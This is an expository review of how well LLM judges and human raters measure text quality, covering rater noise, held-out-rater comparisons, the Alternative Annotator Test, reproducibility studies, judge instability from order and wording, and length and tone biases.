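Correcting for rater noise does not reveal whether a whole panel is consistently measuring something other than the intended quality, because it removes only random error and leaves that difference in the result. For coherence, the correction raises the judge's correlation with the crowdworkers from 0.030 to 0.033, and with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64.

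Narayanan found the difference by measuring how much of the variance in each panel's scores depended on which system wrote the summary. It was 18–34% for the experts and 0.6–1.2% for the crowdworkers, when chance alone would produce about 0.9%. The crowdworkers' scores were therefore no use for ranking the systems, which is the main thing evaluators want from SummEval. Their scores did depend on the article, which accounted for 11–16% of the variance, compared with 6% by chance.

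This check can rule out a panel, but it can't show that a panel is right. A panel that only counted words would pass easily, because the choice of system explains 34% of the variance in summary length.

The two panels also followed different procedures. The crowdworkers rated once, without seeing anyone else's scores, while the experts rated twice and could see one another's first scores the second time. In the first round, the experts agreed less than the crowdworkers (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 for the experts and 0.49 for the crowdworkers), but the experts' alpha rose to 0.71 in the second. Some of that increase may come from experts correcting oversights, and some from deferring to colleagues. Deferring would make their errors less independent, so the reliability formulas would overstate how reliable their average rating is.

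A clerical error could produce the same pattern. If the crowdworkers' ratings had been matched to the wrong summaries of the right articles, they would still agree with one another and vary with the article, but they would be unrelated to the system and nearly unrelated to the experts' scores. There is no direct evidence that this happened. But Narayanan's main statistical check, reproducing the published agreement coefficients, could not have detected it, because moving a whole set of ratings to another summary does not change the agreement within the set.

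The study doesn't settle which panel was right about the summaries, and Narayanan warns against reading it as evidence that crowdworkers do poor work. SummEval's crowdworkers were native English speakers who had passed a screening. Most evaluators could not detect such a split in their own data. Of the 13 collections of ratings Narayanan examined, only SummEval allowed this check for single outputs. Most of the others either lacked a second panel that had scored the same outputs or had merged the ratings before publishing them.

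### What a person would score

Even with a suitable panel, a judge's correlation is hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would do. Researchers often compare the judge with the panel's pooled label, such as the median or majority vote, but compare individual people with one another. This favors the judge, because pooling removes much of the noise in individual ratings.

Suppose six raters each have a reliability of 0.50, and the judge is exactly as good as a seventh. Any two raters correlate at 0.50. The average of all six has a reliability of 0.857, so the judge correlates with it at √(0.50 × 0.857), or 0.65. The judge is no better than any one rater, but it seems better when its 0.65 is compared with the 0.50 between raters. A fair baseline is the correlation between one rater's scores and the average of the other five, which is also 0.65.

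A judge can still beat this baseline. If its scores had no error, it would correlate at 0.93 with the average of the six raters. That figure assumes that the raters make independent errors. If most of them make the same mistake, a judge that avoids it will agree with them less.

*Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) showed that an AI judge can appear to agree with people as well as they agree with each other because of the items that people dispute. In one test, Claude 3 Sonnet judged about 10,000 inference questions, each with five human labels. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha among the human raters, and between the judge's most frequent label and the raters' most frequent label.

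| Questions | Share of all | Among people | Judge and majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agreed | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four agreed | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Three or fewer agreed | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The judge often gave a different answer from people where they were unanimous, but it seems to match them overall because its agreement on disputed questions raised the total. Disputed questions can raise the agreement score of even random labels. If two people give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, they don't agree at all, but a coin toss always matches one of them. Elangovan and colleagues confirmed the effect in a simulation with random labels, and recommend reporting agreement separately for clear and disputed items.

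Splitting the items this way guarantees that people score a perfect 1.00 on the unanimous questions, because the same five labels are used both to select those questions and to calculate the human score. A sixth person would sometimes have answered differently from those five.

### Holding out a rater

He and colleagues addressed both the pooled label and the selection of items. They used three sets of human ratings from software engineering, each with the LLM judge that the original researchers had found best. In the first, three raters had scored each of 1,163 summaries of computer code, and the judge was GPT-4-turbo. In the second, six raters had scored the 400 descriptions of code changes mentioned earlier, and the judge was GPT-4. In the third, nine students had scored the readability of 124 pieces of Java code, and the judge was Mistral Large. The figures are again Krippendorff's alpha.

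| What the raters scored | Among raters | Held-out rater and the rest | Judge and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of Java code summaries | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Content of Python code summaries | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| How well a description says what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| How well a description says why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Readability of code | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 |

The judges seem to beat people on readability and on explaining why a change was made when compared with the agreement among raters, but they do worse than a held-out rater on both, although the readability difference is not statistically significant. The judges also did worse on the conciseness and fluency of the code summaries. He and colleagues then compared the judge with one rater at a time, without any pooling, and people again did better on every criterion.

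Even when one rater is held out, a judge keeps the advantage it gets from how disputed items are selected. Suppose one rater gives a code summary 1 and another gives it 5, so the evaluator calls the summary disputed. A judge that gives it 3 is only two points from each rater, while the raters are four points from each other. The raters' agreement on such items is bound to be low because the evaluator picked the items for their disagreement, but the judge's score played no part in the selection.

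On the code summaries whose content people disputed most, GPT-4-turbo led the held-out raters by 0.43 for both Java and Python. To measure the effect of selecting disputed summaries, He and colleagues had each of the three raters act as the judge in turn, while the other two determined which summaries were disputed and supplied the baseline. The human judges led by an average of 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. On the same summaries and against the same two raters, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30. The three raters cannot all be better than one another, so selection alone can produce a lead of this size.

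With six raters, the team could use three to pick the disputed items and the other three to score them. On disputed descriptions of why a change was made, GPT-4 led by 0.24 in the usual comparison. Its lead was 0.06 against a held-out rater, which was not statistically significant, and 0.03 when separate groups of raters picked and scored the items. It kept a small but significant lead of 0.07 when compared with raters one at a time, but that comparison doesn't correct for selection.

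The way clear items were selected had also exaggerated people's advantage on them. When the rater being tested had no say in which descriptions counted as unanimous, people's agreement on those items fell from 1.00 to 0.93 for what changed and 0.76 for why. GPT-4 was still significantly behind. The warning from Elangovan and colleagues about clear items therefore holds up on this test, but the gap is smaller than their method would suggest.

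Newer models did not consistently do better. On explaining why a change was made, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.60 and 0.64, while the much older GPT-4 scored 0.75. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-4, because the original researchers had chosen it and its prompt as the best of several combinations on this benchmark, and the newer models had to use the same prompt. CodeVisionary, a method in which several AI agents discuss each score, reached 0.52 on readability, above the held-out raters' 0.40. This lead was statistically significant in one check, so an AI judge can apparently match a panel's ratings more closely than a typical member does, at least when the members agree as little as these students did.

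For evaluators who need a single number, He and colleagues propose a score based on the average distance between the judge's ratings and each person's. A scorer that uses only how often people give each rating gets 0, and one that is as close to the raters as they are to one another gets 1. Items count for more when people agree on them, so the disputed explanations of why a change was made are half of all the items but get 17% of the weight. GPT-4 scored 0.87 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.76. A score above 1 would mean the judge is unusually close to the panel's shared view, which could be wrong.

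### The Alternative Annotator Test

These comparisons still leave open how close to people a judge has to be before an evaluator can use it. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Calderon, Reichart and Dror, turns the held-out comparison into a test that a judge passes or fails. It needs at least three raters, and its designers suggest 50 to 100 outputs. The steps are as follows:

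1. Hold out one rater. For each output, work out how closely that rater agrees with the remaining raters, and how closely the judge does. With labels, this is the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label. With numerical scores, it is a measure of distance from theirs.
2. Find the share of outputs on which the judge was at least as close as the held-out rater, and the share on which the rater was at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
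3. Subtract an allowance from the rater's share, because people cost more than the judge. The suggested allowance is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
4. Use a paired t-test to see whether the judge's share is significantly above the rater's reduced share. If it is, the judge wins against that rater.
5. Do the same for every other rater, and adjust the results for the number of tests.
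6. Pass the judge if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose an expert is closer to the others on 20 outputs out of 100, the judge is closer on 15, and they tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 0.80 and the expert's is 0.85. The allowance of 0.2 lowers the expert's share to 0.65. The judge wins because its share is 0.15 higher, a lead of about 2.5 standard errors. If the rater were a crowdworker, the allowance would be 0.1 and the reduced share would be 0.75. The judge would not win, because its lead of 0.05 would be less than one standard error.

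A judge can therefore pass while doing slightly worse than every rater it faced. Passing supports only the conclusion that, for this criterion and outputs like these, the judge is an acceptable substitute for one more rater of the same kind, given what it saves. The size of the allowance largely determines the result. In an analysis of four models, nearly all passed on nearly every dataset when the allowance was above 0.3, and all failed on every dataset but one when it was below 0.05. Under the paper's method, researchers may use any allowance they can justify, so it is safer to fix one before seeing the results.

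*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* goes further and says researchers can confidently rely on the judge's scores once they have applied the procedure. Its own results on SummEval give reasons for caution. The experts gave 89% of the summaries a 5 for consistency with the article. A small Mistral model also gave mostly 5s and passed on this criterion, although its scores over all four criteria correlated at only 0.12 with the experts'. A judge that gives nearly everything a 5 is of little use for finding summaries that misreport the article. The paper suggests giving more weight to rare scores in such cases.

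The test also assumes that the panel is right. Calderon and colleagues prove that the best possible judge, by their measure, always returns the majority label or the average score, so a judge that corrected the majority would do worse. If the raters are weak, a judge can pass by being better than they are without being good. Calderon and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how well their raters agreed. Agreement doesn't guarantee that the raters are good, however. SummEval's crowdworkers agreed reasonably well, but going by Narayanan's correlations, one of the SummEval experts would probably fail a test that used those crowdworkers as the panel.

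Passing the test also does not justify replacing a whole panel with one judge, because the test compares the judge with a single person. In the earlier example, one rater had a reliability of 0.50 and the average of six had 0.857. Running the judge six times would not bring the same improvement, because the runs would share most of their errors.

Results on one criterion don't carry over to another. Most of the six models in the paper passed on the coherence and relevance of the SummEval summaries but failed on consistency and fluency. None of the six passed when tested on all four criteria together without examples. Showing GPT-4o-mini four scored examples raised the average share of experts it beat from 0 to 77%.

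### Testing with a changing group of raters

The original test works only if each person rates many of the same outputs, which is often impractical in large studies. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version without this requirement. For each output, it draws three human ratings at random and replaces one with the judge's. It then compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the replacement, and repeats this on many random samples of outputs. A judge passes if the results rule out, at the 5% significance level, a rise of more than 10% in disagreement. For example, if alpha among people is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so disagreement may rise to 0.44 and alpha may fall to 0.56. On SummEval, alpha rose from 0.60 to 0.65 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, and fell to 0.54 with GPT-5.6 Terra.

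Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on up to 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs. They passed in 95 when a pass with any of up to five prompting methods counted, but trying several methods gives a model more chances to pass by luck. The task made a large difference. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasiveness.

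One dataset contained photographs with known correct labels, so the test's verdicts could be checked against the truth. People had identified the photographs with 94% accuracy. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is better evidence for the test than agreement between raters could be, though it comes from a task with clear right answers.

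The test is less informative when people barely agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random never passed when people's alpha was above 0.1, but began to pass below that level because the allowance grows as people disagree more. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs had a lower alpha.

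A judge can also pass when the raters are divided. In another simulation, a larger and a smaller group of raters held different views, and a judge that followed the larger group usually passed. For studies that need to represent both groups, Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each, which requires at least three ratings per output from each group.

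## How stable human ratings and automatic scores are when repeated

Some human evaluations give nearly identical results when another team repeats them with new raters, despite people's reputation for inconsistency. An LLM judge can change its verdict when someone swaps the order of two answers, even though automatic metrics are known for being consistent.

### Repeating a whole human study

Raters can disagree about single outputs and still produce stable averages. The direct test of this stability is to repeat the whole study with new raters. ReproHum, a project led by Anya Belz with partner laboratories in several countries, set out to do this for published evaluations of generated text.

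For *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) searched a leading conference and a leading journal in language technology for papers from 2018 to 2022 that mentioned "human evaluation" and "participants". They found 177 and dropped 61, including those that would have cost over $2,000 to repeat or needed specialists such as doctors. Fewer than 5% of the remaining 116 gave enough public information to repeat the evaluation. The number of raters was unclear in 59 of the 116.

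The team wrote to the researchers behind all 116 papers, and 39% replied. Many who replied could not help, most often because a graduate student had left and nobody had kept the files. Ultimately, 13% of the papers were usable. The team chose six experiments to repeat and found flaws or errors in five, some serious enough to make the original conclusions unreliable.

These figures show poor record-keeping and some poor design, but they don't measure how much ratings change when a study is repeated. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) measures this for 26 experiments, each repeated once or twice. Its main measure is a coefficient of variation adjusted for small samples. For two studies, this is almost exactly the difference between their scores as a percentage of the average, once the scale is shifted to start at 0.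 For example, one system's questions and answers about children's stories scored 4.71 out of 5 for readability the first time and 3.85 the second. The scale starts at 1, so these scores become 3.71 and 2.85, and the coefficient is 0.86/3.28, or 26%.

The team treats a coefficient of up to about 10% as good, 10–30% as medium and anything higher as poor. By that standard, repeatability was good in 8 of the 26 experiments, medium in 13 and poor in 5. The table shows the six experiments from the 2025 round.

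| What raters judged | Raters in each study | Coefficient | Pairs of systems ranked in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness of summaries | 7 | 1% | 6 of 6 |
| Closeness in meaning of paraphrases | 120 in each repeat | 4% | 6 of 6 in both repeats |
| Readability of questions and answers | 5 | 26% | 3 of 3 |
| Meaning kept in rewritten sentences | 6 | 30% | 6 of 15 |
| Overall quality of summaries | 4 | 34% | 1 of 1 in one repeat, 0 of 1 in the other |
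| Factual errors in definitions | 2 | 59% | 1 of 3 |

The new readability raters were stricter but ranked the systems in the same order, so the study's conclusion held. In the study of rewritten sentences, the system that originally came first, with 90 out of 100, came last in the repeat, with 46. In the study of definitions, the original raters agreed that 16% of one system's definitions and 67% of another's contained an error. The new raters put all three systems between 51% and 57%.

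The coefficient depends on how researchers express a score, so it should be read alongside the ranking. If they had reported the share of definitions without errors, the same data would have given a coefficient of 43% instead of 59%. The two worst results among the 26 experiments, 150% and 85%, came from asking raters to count redundancies and contradicted facts. If most of those counts were small, counting one or two more would have changed the coefficient a lot.

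The 26 experiments probably repeat better than most, since their authors had kept the materials and could explain what they did.

### What makes a human study repeatable

Identical experiments can give different results because of the particular outputs or raters sampled, or because of poor experimental practice, according to Thomson, Reiter and colleagues (2025). Using more raters helps with the first problem. In the ReproNLP results, 13 of the 14 experiments with at least seven raters had a coefficient below 23%. But three experiments with only three raters, who scored summaries 0, 1 or 2, had coefficients between 3% and 10%, so a small panel can be enough for a simple task.

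Ratings also seem to repeat better when the questions are simple. Six of the eight experiments that repeated well gave raters three options or fewer. Experiments averaged 16% when raters compared outputs and 23% when they scored each one. These features often occurred together, and 26 experiments are too few to show how much each one contributed.

A small panel is riskier than the number of ratings suggests, because one rater's habits affect every output that person scores. Suppose raters compare system A with system B, and A leads by an average of 0.15 points. Raters differ in how much they favour A, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and each comparison has a further random error of 1 point. If three raters judge 100 different pairs of outputs each, the standard error of A's lead is

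$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2^2}{3}+\frac{1^2}{300}} = 0.13$$

An evaluator who treats the 300 comparisons as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.06 and think A's lead, at about 2.5 standard errors, was significant. The lead is really about 1.2 standard errors, and a repeat with three new raters could easily put B ahead. Thirty raters judging ten pairs each would also give 300 comparisons, but with a standard error of 0.07. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also found, in simulations based on real ratings, that ignoring raters' behaviour across items made p-values substantially too low, so differences between models looked more certain than they were. The paper recommends having more people rate each item.

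Ratings from large crowds can change somewhat when a study is repeated. In *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026), a second crowd, with 425 participants for translations and 120 for summaries, rated the texts on four pairs of adjectives, a shorter form of the first crowd's questionnaire. After the researchers filtered the data, the two rounds correlated at about 0.8. They could not tell whether the difference came from the shorter questionnaire or the new participants.

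Clearer instructions should help when raters understand a question differently. *ReproHum #0087-01* (2024), a report on one of the project's repeat studies, lists poorly defined criteria and too little training among the flaws of human evaluation. But people can also use the same form differently. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, could not reproduce an evaluation of fluency, and their participants were more likely than the original ones to prefer one system's response. Without the original individual answers or access to the same pool of participants, they had little chance of finding out why.

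There is little evidence on rater training. The ReproHum team had planned to study it, but none of the 28 experiments they examined in detail had an explicit training session, and only one had a practice session. About three-quarters gave raters instructions or definitions.

### Formulas repeat exactly, if the settings do

The simplest way to test an automatic metric's stability is to score the same outputs twice. Xiao and colleagues did this in 2023 with 16 metrics on SummEval's summaries. For each run, they averaged each metric's scores for each of 17 systems, then correlated the two sets of averages. Fixed formulas such as ROUGE gave the same scores both times. G-Eval, which uses an LLM judge, was less stable, and the correlations for some versions fell below 0.9, the conventional threshold for good reliability. G-Eval was more stable with GPT-4 as the judge than with GPT-3.5. Each average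 covered 100 summaries, so scores for single summaries would have varied more. Xiao and colleagues advised averaging several runs.

A formula that repeats exactly on the same outputs can still give a different result on new ones. Xiao and colleagues estimated this for METEOR, a word-matching metric that also gives credit for synonyms. The systems' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.38 on a normalised scale, and METEOR's consistency across articles was 0.966, so the typical error in one system's average was

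$$0.38\sqrt{1-0.966} = 0.07$$

They concluded that a gap of less than 0.07 between two systems was of little interest. A stricter limit would be about 0.10, because the gap includes the errors in both averages. ROUGE was less consistent across articles when it matched longer runs of words, but a larger test set would reduce this problem.

Two teams can also get different scores from the same formula if they prepare the text differently. For example, a BLEU score depends on whether the software treats "don't" as one word or two. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that researchers had confirmed a reproducibility problem even with BLEU. It also cites a study of text mining in which missing information about the data caused 80% of failed reproductions. Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by publishing their code and settings, which is much easier than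 reassembling a panel of raters.

### Run, order, wording and model

An LLM judge has more settings than a metric computed by a formula. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as the model together with its prompt format, scoring instructions and sampling settings, the software that runs it, and the program that extracts its verdict. Under this definition, changing any of these makes a new judge, which may score differently.

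Variation between runs now seems to be the smaller problem. In a 2026 test, two small models scored each answer three times on a 100-point scale. One gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and the other did so for 92.3%. In a pilot study, Zhu ran Claude Haiku 4.5 twice on 20 answers and got identical scores. These results cover only a few models and tasks, so an evaluator still needs to check how consistently a new judge scores.

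Repeating a judgment improves accuracy less when the runs tend to make the same errors. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had the same model judge each pair of answers several times and took the majority verdict. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, the errors of repeated runs correlated at 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. Under the paper's statistical model, a judge that is right 75% of the time would reach 90% with five independent votes, but only about 76% if the votes had an error correlation of 0.70. The statistical model predicted the accuracy of the real majority verdicts with a median error of less than one percentage point. Juries of different models also gained less accuracy than independent votes would have.

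Changing the order of the answers has a larger effect. On LLMBar, reversing the order changed 32% of the verdicts by Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest judge, and 11.7–14.7% of those by the MiniMax models. More accurate judges changed fewer verdicts. Usami and colleagues also tested pairs of differently worded answers that met the same number of requirements, so neither deserved to win. Llama-3.1-8B chose the answer in the same position in both orders for 58 of 60 pairs, and Qwen2.5-32B did so for 5. Repeating the original prompt can't reveal this fault, because a judge that always chose the first answer would give the same verdict every time.

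The wording of the instructions can matter even more. Usami and colleagues gave two judges a neutral and a stricter version of the instructions for 102 tasks from RewardBench 2, a set of requests with answers marked as good or bad. With the stricter wording, Qwen2.5-32B chose the answer marked as good 58.8% of the time instead of 82.4%, and Qwen3.6-35B 79.4% instead of 87.3%. Ties counted as failures, so the judges may not have picked more bad answers. In an earlier experiment, stricter wording had mainly produced more ties. Neither judge favored one of two identical answers under either wording, so passing that basic check did not guarantee useful verdicts.

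Replacing the model is a further source of change, and a larger or newer judge is not always better. Yang and colleagues compared several judges on four sets of human or expert labels:

| Test set | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Most accurate judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 0.463 | 0.678 | GLM-5.1, 0.900 |
| PandaLM | 0.779 | 0.769 | MiniMax-M2.7, 0.857 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.625 | 0.688 | mimo-v2-pro, 0.742 |
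| Judge's Verdict | 0.595 | 0.530 | GLM-5.1, 0.680 |

Accuracy on the pairwise sets changed by at most 0.022 between successive MiniMax releases, and none of the changes was statistically significant. But two judges with similar accuracy can still disagree often. If each is right about 85% of pairs but they make different mistakes, they could disagree on as many as 30%. A developer who changes judges therefore needs to score the old outputs again before comparing them with new ones.

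The program that reads the verdicts can change the results too. Yang and colleagues had pairs of models debate their verdicts, which raised measured accuracy by up to 32 percentage points. But whenever the program could not read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and nobody logged how often that happened. Part of the gain may therefore have come from counting unreadable replies as votes for A.

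### Judges that agree with one another

A judge can give consistent scores that measure the wrong thing. Xiao and colleagues found that G-Eval's coherence scores, produced with GPT-4, correlated at 0.65 with experts' coherence scores but at 0.75 with both their fluency and their relevance scores. G-Eval's own coherence and relevance scores correlated at 0.90, so they gave nearly the same ranking.

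Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, reports a wider gap between repeatability and agreement with people. Two small judges scored 300 short replies by a version of GPT-2, a very small and old model, and each gave nearly every reply the same score on all three runs. Nine people scored every reply from 0 to 100.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score on all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
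| Correlation with the human average | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average excess over the human score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The judge whose scores were more consistent when repeated was the less accurate one. Rater noise can't explain the low correlations between the judges and people, because the ratings of any two of the nine people correlated at 0.967 on average, far higher than in most studies of generated text. The two judges' scores correlated at 0.531 with each other, so they shared some preferences that the people did not. On factual questions, the judges correlated at 0.592 and 0.678 with people, but on mathematics LLaMA's correlation was only 0.026. The study shows that a judge can be consistent without being accurate, but both judges are small and outdated, so it doesn't show how often this happens with current ones.

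*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights, with three prompts. Three senior law students and three LLM judges then scored how comprehensively the model had covered each of four legal steps, compared with the court's reasoning. The students scored 22 cases. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.41 among the LLM judges and 0.09 among the students. But the LLM judges' scores correlated weakly with the students' average, at 0.33 for GPT-5.5, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7.

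Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges were reliable but not a valid substitute for people. The judges clearly had something in common that the students did not share. However, the low alpha makes the students look less consistent than they were. Their scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, but most were 4 or 5, and alpha can be low when scores vary so little, even if raters mostly agree. With the least detailed prompt, the judges marked 8% of the steps as missing, compared with 4% for the students. Missing steps scored 0, which widened the spread of the judges' scores and may have raised their alpha.

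The narrow range also limits how well any judge could have done. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an alpha of 0.09 for one student implies a reliability of about 0.23 for the average of three, which caps a judge's expected correlation with that average at about 0.48. GPT-5.5's 0.33 is about two-thirds of that maximum, so its result is better than it first appears, while Claude's 0.16 is about a third. The calculation is rough, partly because alpha is also lowered by differences in strictness, which need not lower a correlation.

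The judges also didn't always agree with each other more than the students did. When they scored conciseness, alpha was 0.08 among the judges and 0.11 among the students. The study is good evidence against replacing the students' scores for individual analyses with a judge's. But the two groups ranked the three prompts in the same order on both criteria, so either would have led the researchers to the same prompt.

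Shared preferences among LLM judges also complicate a proposal to use the judges to settle disputes between human studies. Huidrom and Belz (2025) examined cases in which two repeats of a human evaluation contradicted each other. Each time, several LLM judges agreed strongly with one another and with one of the repeats. The ReproNLP team used the same check on the study of factual errors in definitions. The LLM judges' results correlated at 0.98 with the original study and −0.16 with the repeat, which the team took as a sign that the original was probably closer to the truth. The judges' agreement with one another is weak evidence, because models with the same mistaken preference would also agree. Their match with a separate human study is better evidence, but the comparison covers only three systems, so a random ranking would match the original order one time in six.

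### A coefficient that describes the answers

Evaluators sometimes try to measure a judge's reliability from a single run, without human labels. If the judge works through a checklist, they can calculate an internal-consistency coefficient such as Kuder and Richardson's KR-20, which was devised for tests with right and wrong answers. But the coefficient can fail to reflect a judge's mistakes. On Zhu's science answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.522 despite its mistakes, while a perfect judge would have scored 0.523.

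KR-20 measures how strongly the items on a checklist correlate, so it is high when an answer containing one claim is likely to contain the others. Its standardised version is the Spearman–Brown formula, with checklist items in place of raters and the average correlation between items in place of one rater's reliability. Zhu had put claims into the answers largely at random, so the correct verdicts on pairs of items correlated at only 0.098 on average. With ten items, the formula gives 0.52 even for a judge who makes no errors.

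A judge's errors can raise or lower KR-20. If Claude's errors had been random, KR-20 would have averaged 0.470. They were concentrated in certain answers and questions, which brought it back up to 0.522, so its near-perfect match with the KR-20 from the correct verdicts was partly luck. In Zhu's simulations, KR-20 was 0.451 for a judge with a 10% error rate on one set of answers, and 0.457 for a judge with a 20% error rate on a more varied set.

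Two other single-run statistics had the same weakness. With a pass mark of five claims out of ten, Claude made the correct pass-or-fail decision for 92.8% of the answers. Claude's dependability index, which is easy to mistake for that percentage, was 0.60, compared with only 0.54 for a judge that made no mistakes. Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which estimates whether a result would hold up with a different sample of checklist items, was 0.81 for Claude and 0.78 for the perfect judge.

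Zhu recommends measurements that depend on the judge itself:

- To find out how often the judge makes the right decision, compare its verdicts with correct labels and report the accuracy with a margin of error.
- To find out what kind of mistakes it makes, report how often it accepts claims that are absent and rejects claims that are present, overall and for each checklist item.
- To find out whether the wording matters, reword the instructions several times and measure how much the verdicts change. Running one prompt repeatedly doesn't test this.

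The rates for each item can show which items to repair. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of Claude's 85 errors. In one case, Claude credited an answer about refrigerators with saying that the liquid passes through an expansion valve, although the answer never mentioned a valve. The developer could rewrite that checklist item and test it again.

Anyone who still reports an internal-consistency coefficient should also give its value for the correct verdicts and say how much the answers varied. Zhu also reports unusable verdicts. Claude's output was unreadable for 30 of the 210 answers, and counting all 30 as errors would raise its error rate from 4.7% to 18.3%.

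## What scores reward besides quality, and what optimisation does to them

A rater or metric can give consistent scores by responding to quality or to features that often accompany it, such as a confident tone or a long answer. Rewarding these features may do little harm as long as good answers tend to have them. It matters more when developers use the score to choose or train their systems, because they can then raise the score by changing only those features.

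### Human raters and confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people notice. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides under hidden instructions to be authoritative and persuasive, to sound cautious and uncertain, to use simple language, or to use complex language. Separate groups of crowdworkers gave the 1,500 outputs an overall score, marked the kinds of error in them, and rated how assertive and complex they were. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves.

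The crowdworkers reported factual errors less often than the researchers did, and the gap grew as the writing became more confident. It was about 5 percentage points for cautious outputs, 16 for outputs with no instruction about tone, and 22 for assertive ones. The crowdworkers reported more factual errors in the cautious outputs than in those with no tone instruction. The researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their marks are not a neutral standard. Complex language did not have a similar effect on the crowdworkers' reports of factual errors.

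Overall scores were also a poor guide to accuracy. In a separate experiment with 900 outputs, refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a response written for a different request. Raters scored it lower than the other response more than 97% of the time. But they also tended to say that it contained factual errors and contradicted itself, although neither fault depends on the request. Like the schoolchildren who rated their classmates' courtesy, they seem to have let a general impression influence their answers to specific questions.

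Professional translators can be distracted in a similar way. In WMT's 2025 competition, translations into Serbian had to be in Cyrillic, but some systems used the Latin alphabet, which Serbian readers also know. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that raters apparently marked every word of some of these passages as an error, without looking for mistakes, and gave them scores ranging from 10 to 90. In a sample of 40 documents translated by one system, UvA-MT, the raters marked 76.6% of the words, while a researcher who marked the same documents again marked only 14.7%. The wrong alphabet was a real fault, but the original marks did not show how well the system had translated.

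Chen and colleagues measured how well appearance alone predicts people's choices. They built simple predictors from features such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words. One predictor chose the same answer as human voters in 67.4% of pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Guessing would match the voters in 50% of pairs. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that people agree with one another on 81–82% of MT-Bench comparisons. The predictor therefore gets roughly halfway from guessing to human agreement, though the 67.4% and 81–82% figures may cover different pairs.

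Chen and colleagues suggest that people may largely be voting for length on these questions, but their data can't confirm it. Longer answers may also be more complete, in which case the predictor benefits from a real link between length and quality. Either way, a judge could agree with many of these votes without understanding the answers.

Cues such as length and style are hard to remove from a test set. RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with one marked as better, keeps the better answers short so that judges don't benefit from preferring long ones. But in the released set, always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench, which presents each pair in several styles, removes these cues more effectively. A predictor based on appearance got only 54.7% of its pairs right.

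### LLM judges and length

Many newer LLM judges show little bias towards long answers, at least on some tests. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and measured a length bias below 0.011 for all of them and below 0.005 for 17. The paper warns against generalising, because the tests used one set of instructions and one measure of length bias. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the correlation between a sentence's length and a judge's grade was also small, at 0.025 to 0.114.

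Effects are larger in tests that add filler to an answer. Yang, Hou and Yang added a harmless stock phrase to answers in LLMBar and measured a bias of 0.547 for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for the stronger MiniMax models. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the direction of the bias also varied between judges. Three of its five judges preferred padded answers, by 0.24 to 0.44 on the paper's scale, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04) and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version (−0.12).

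As a control, the same paper included pairs in which the researchers had cut one answer short, so the longer one was better. All five judges chose the complete answer in 88–100% of these pairs. A judge that simply favoured shorter answers would have failed this control, so testing whether a judge can tell content from filler requires both kinds of pair.

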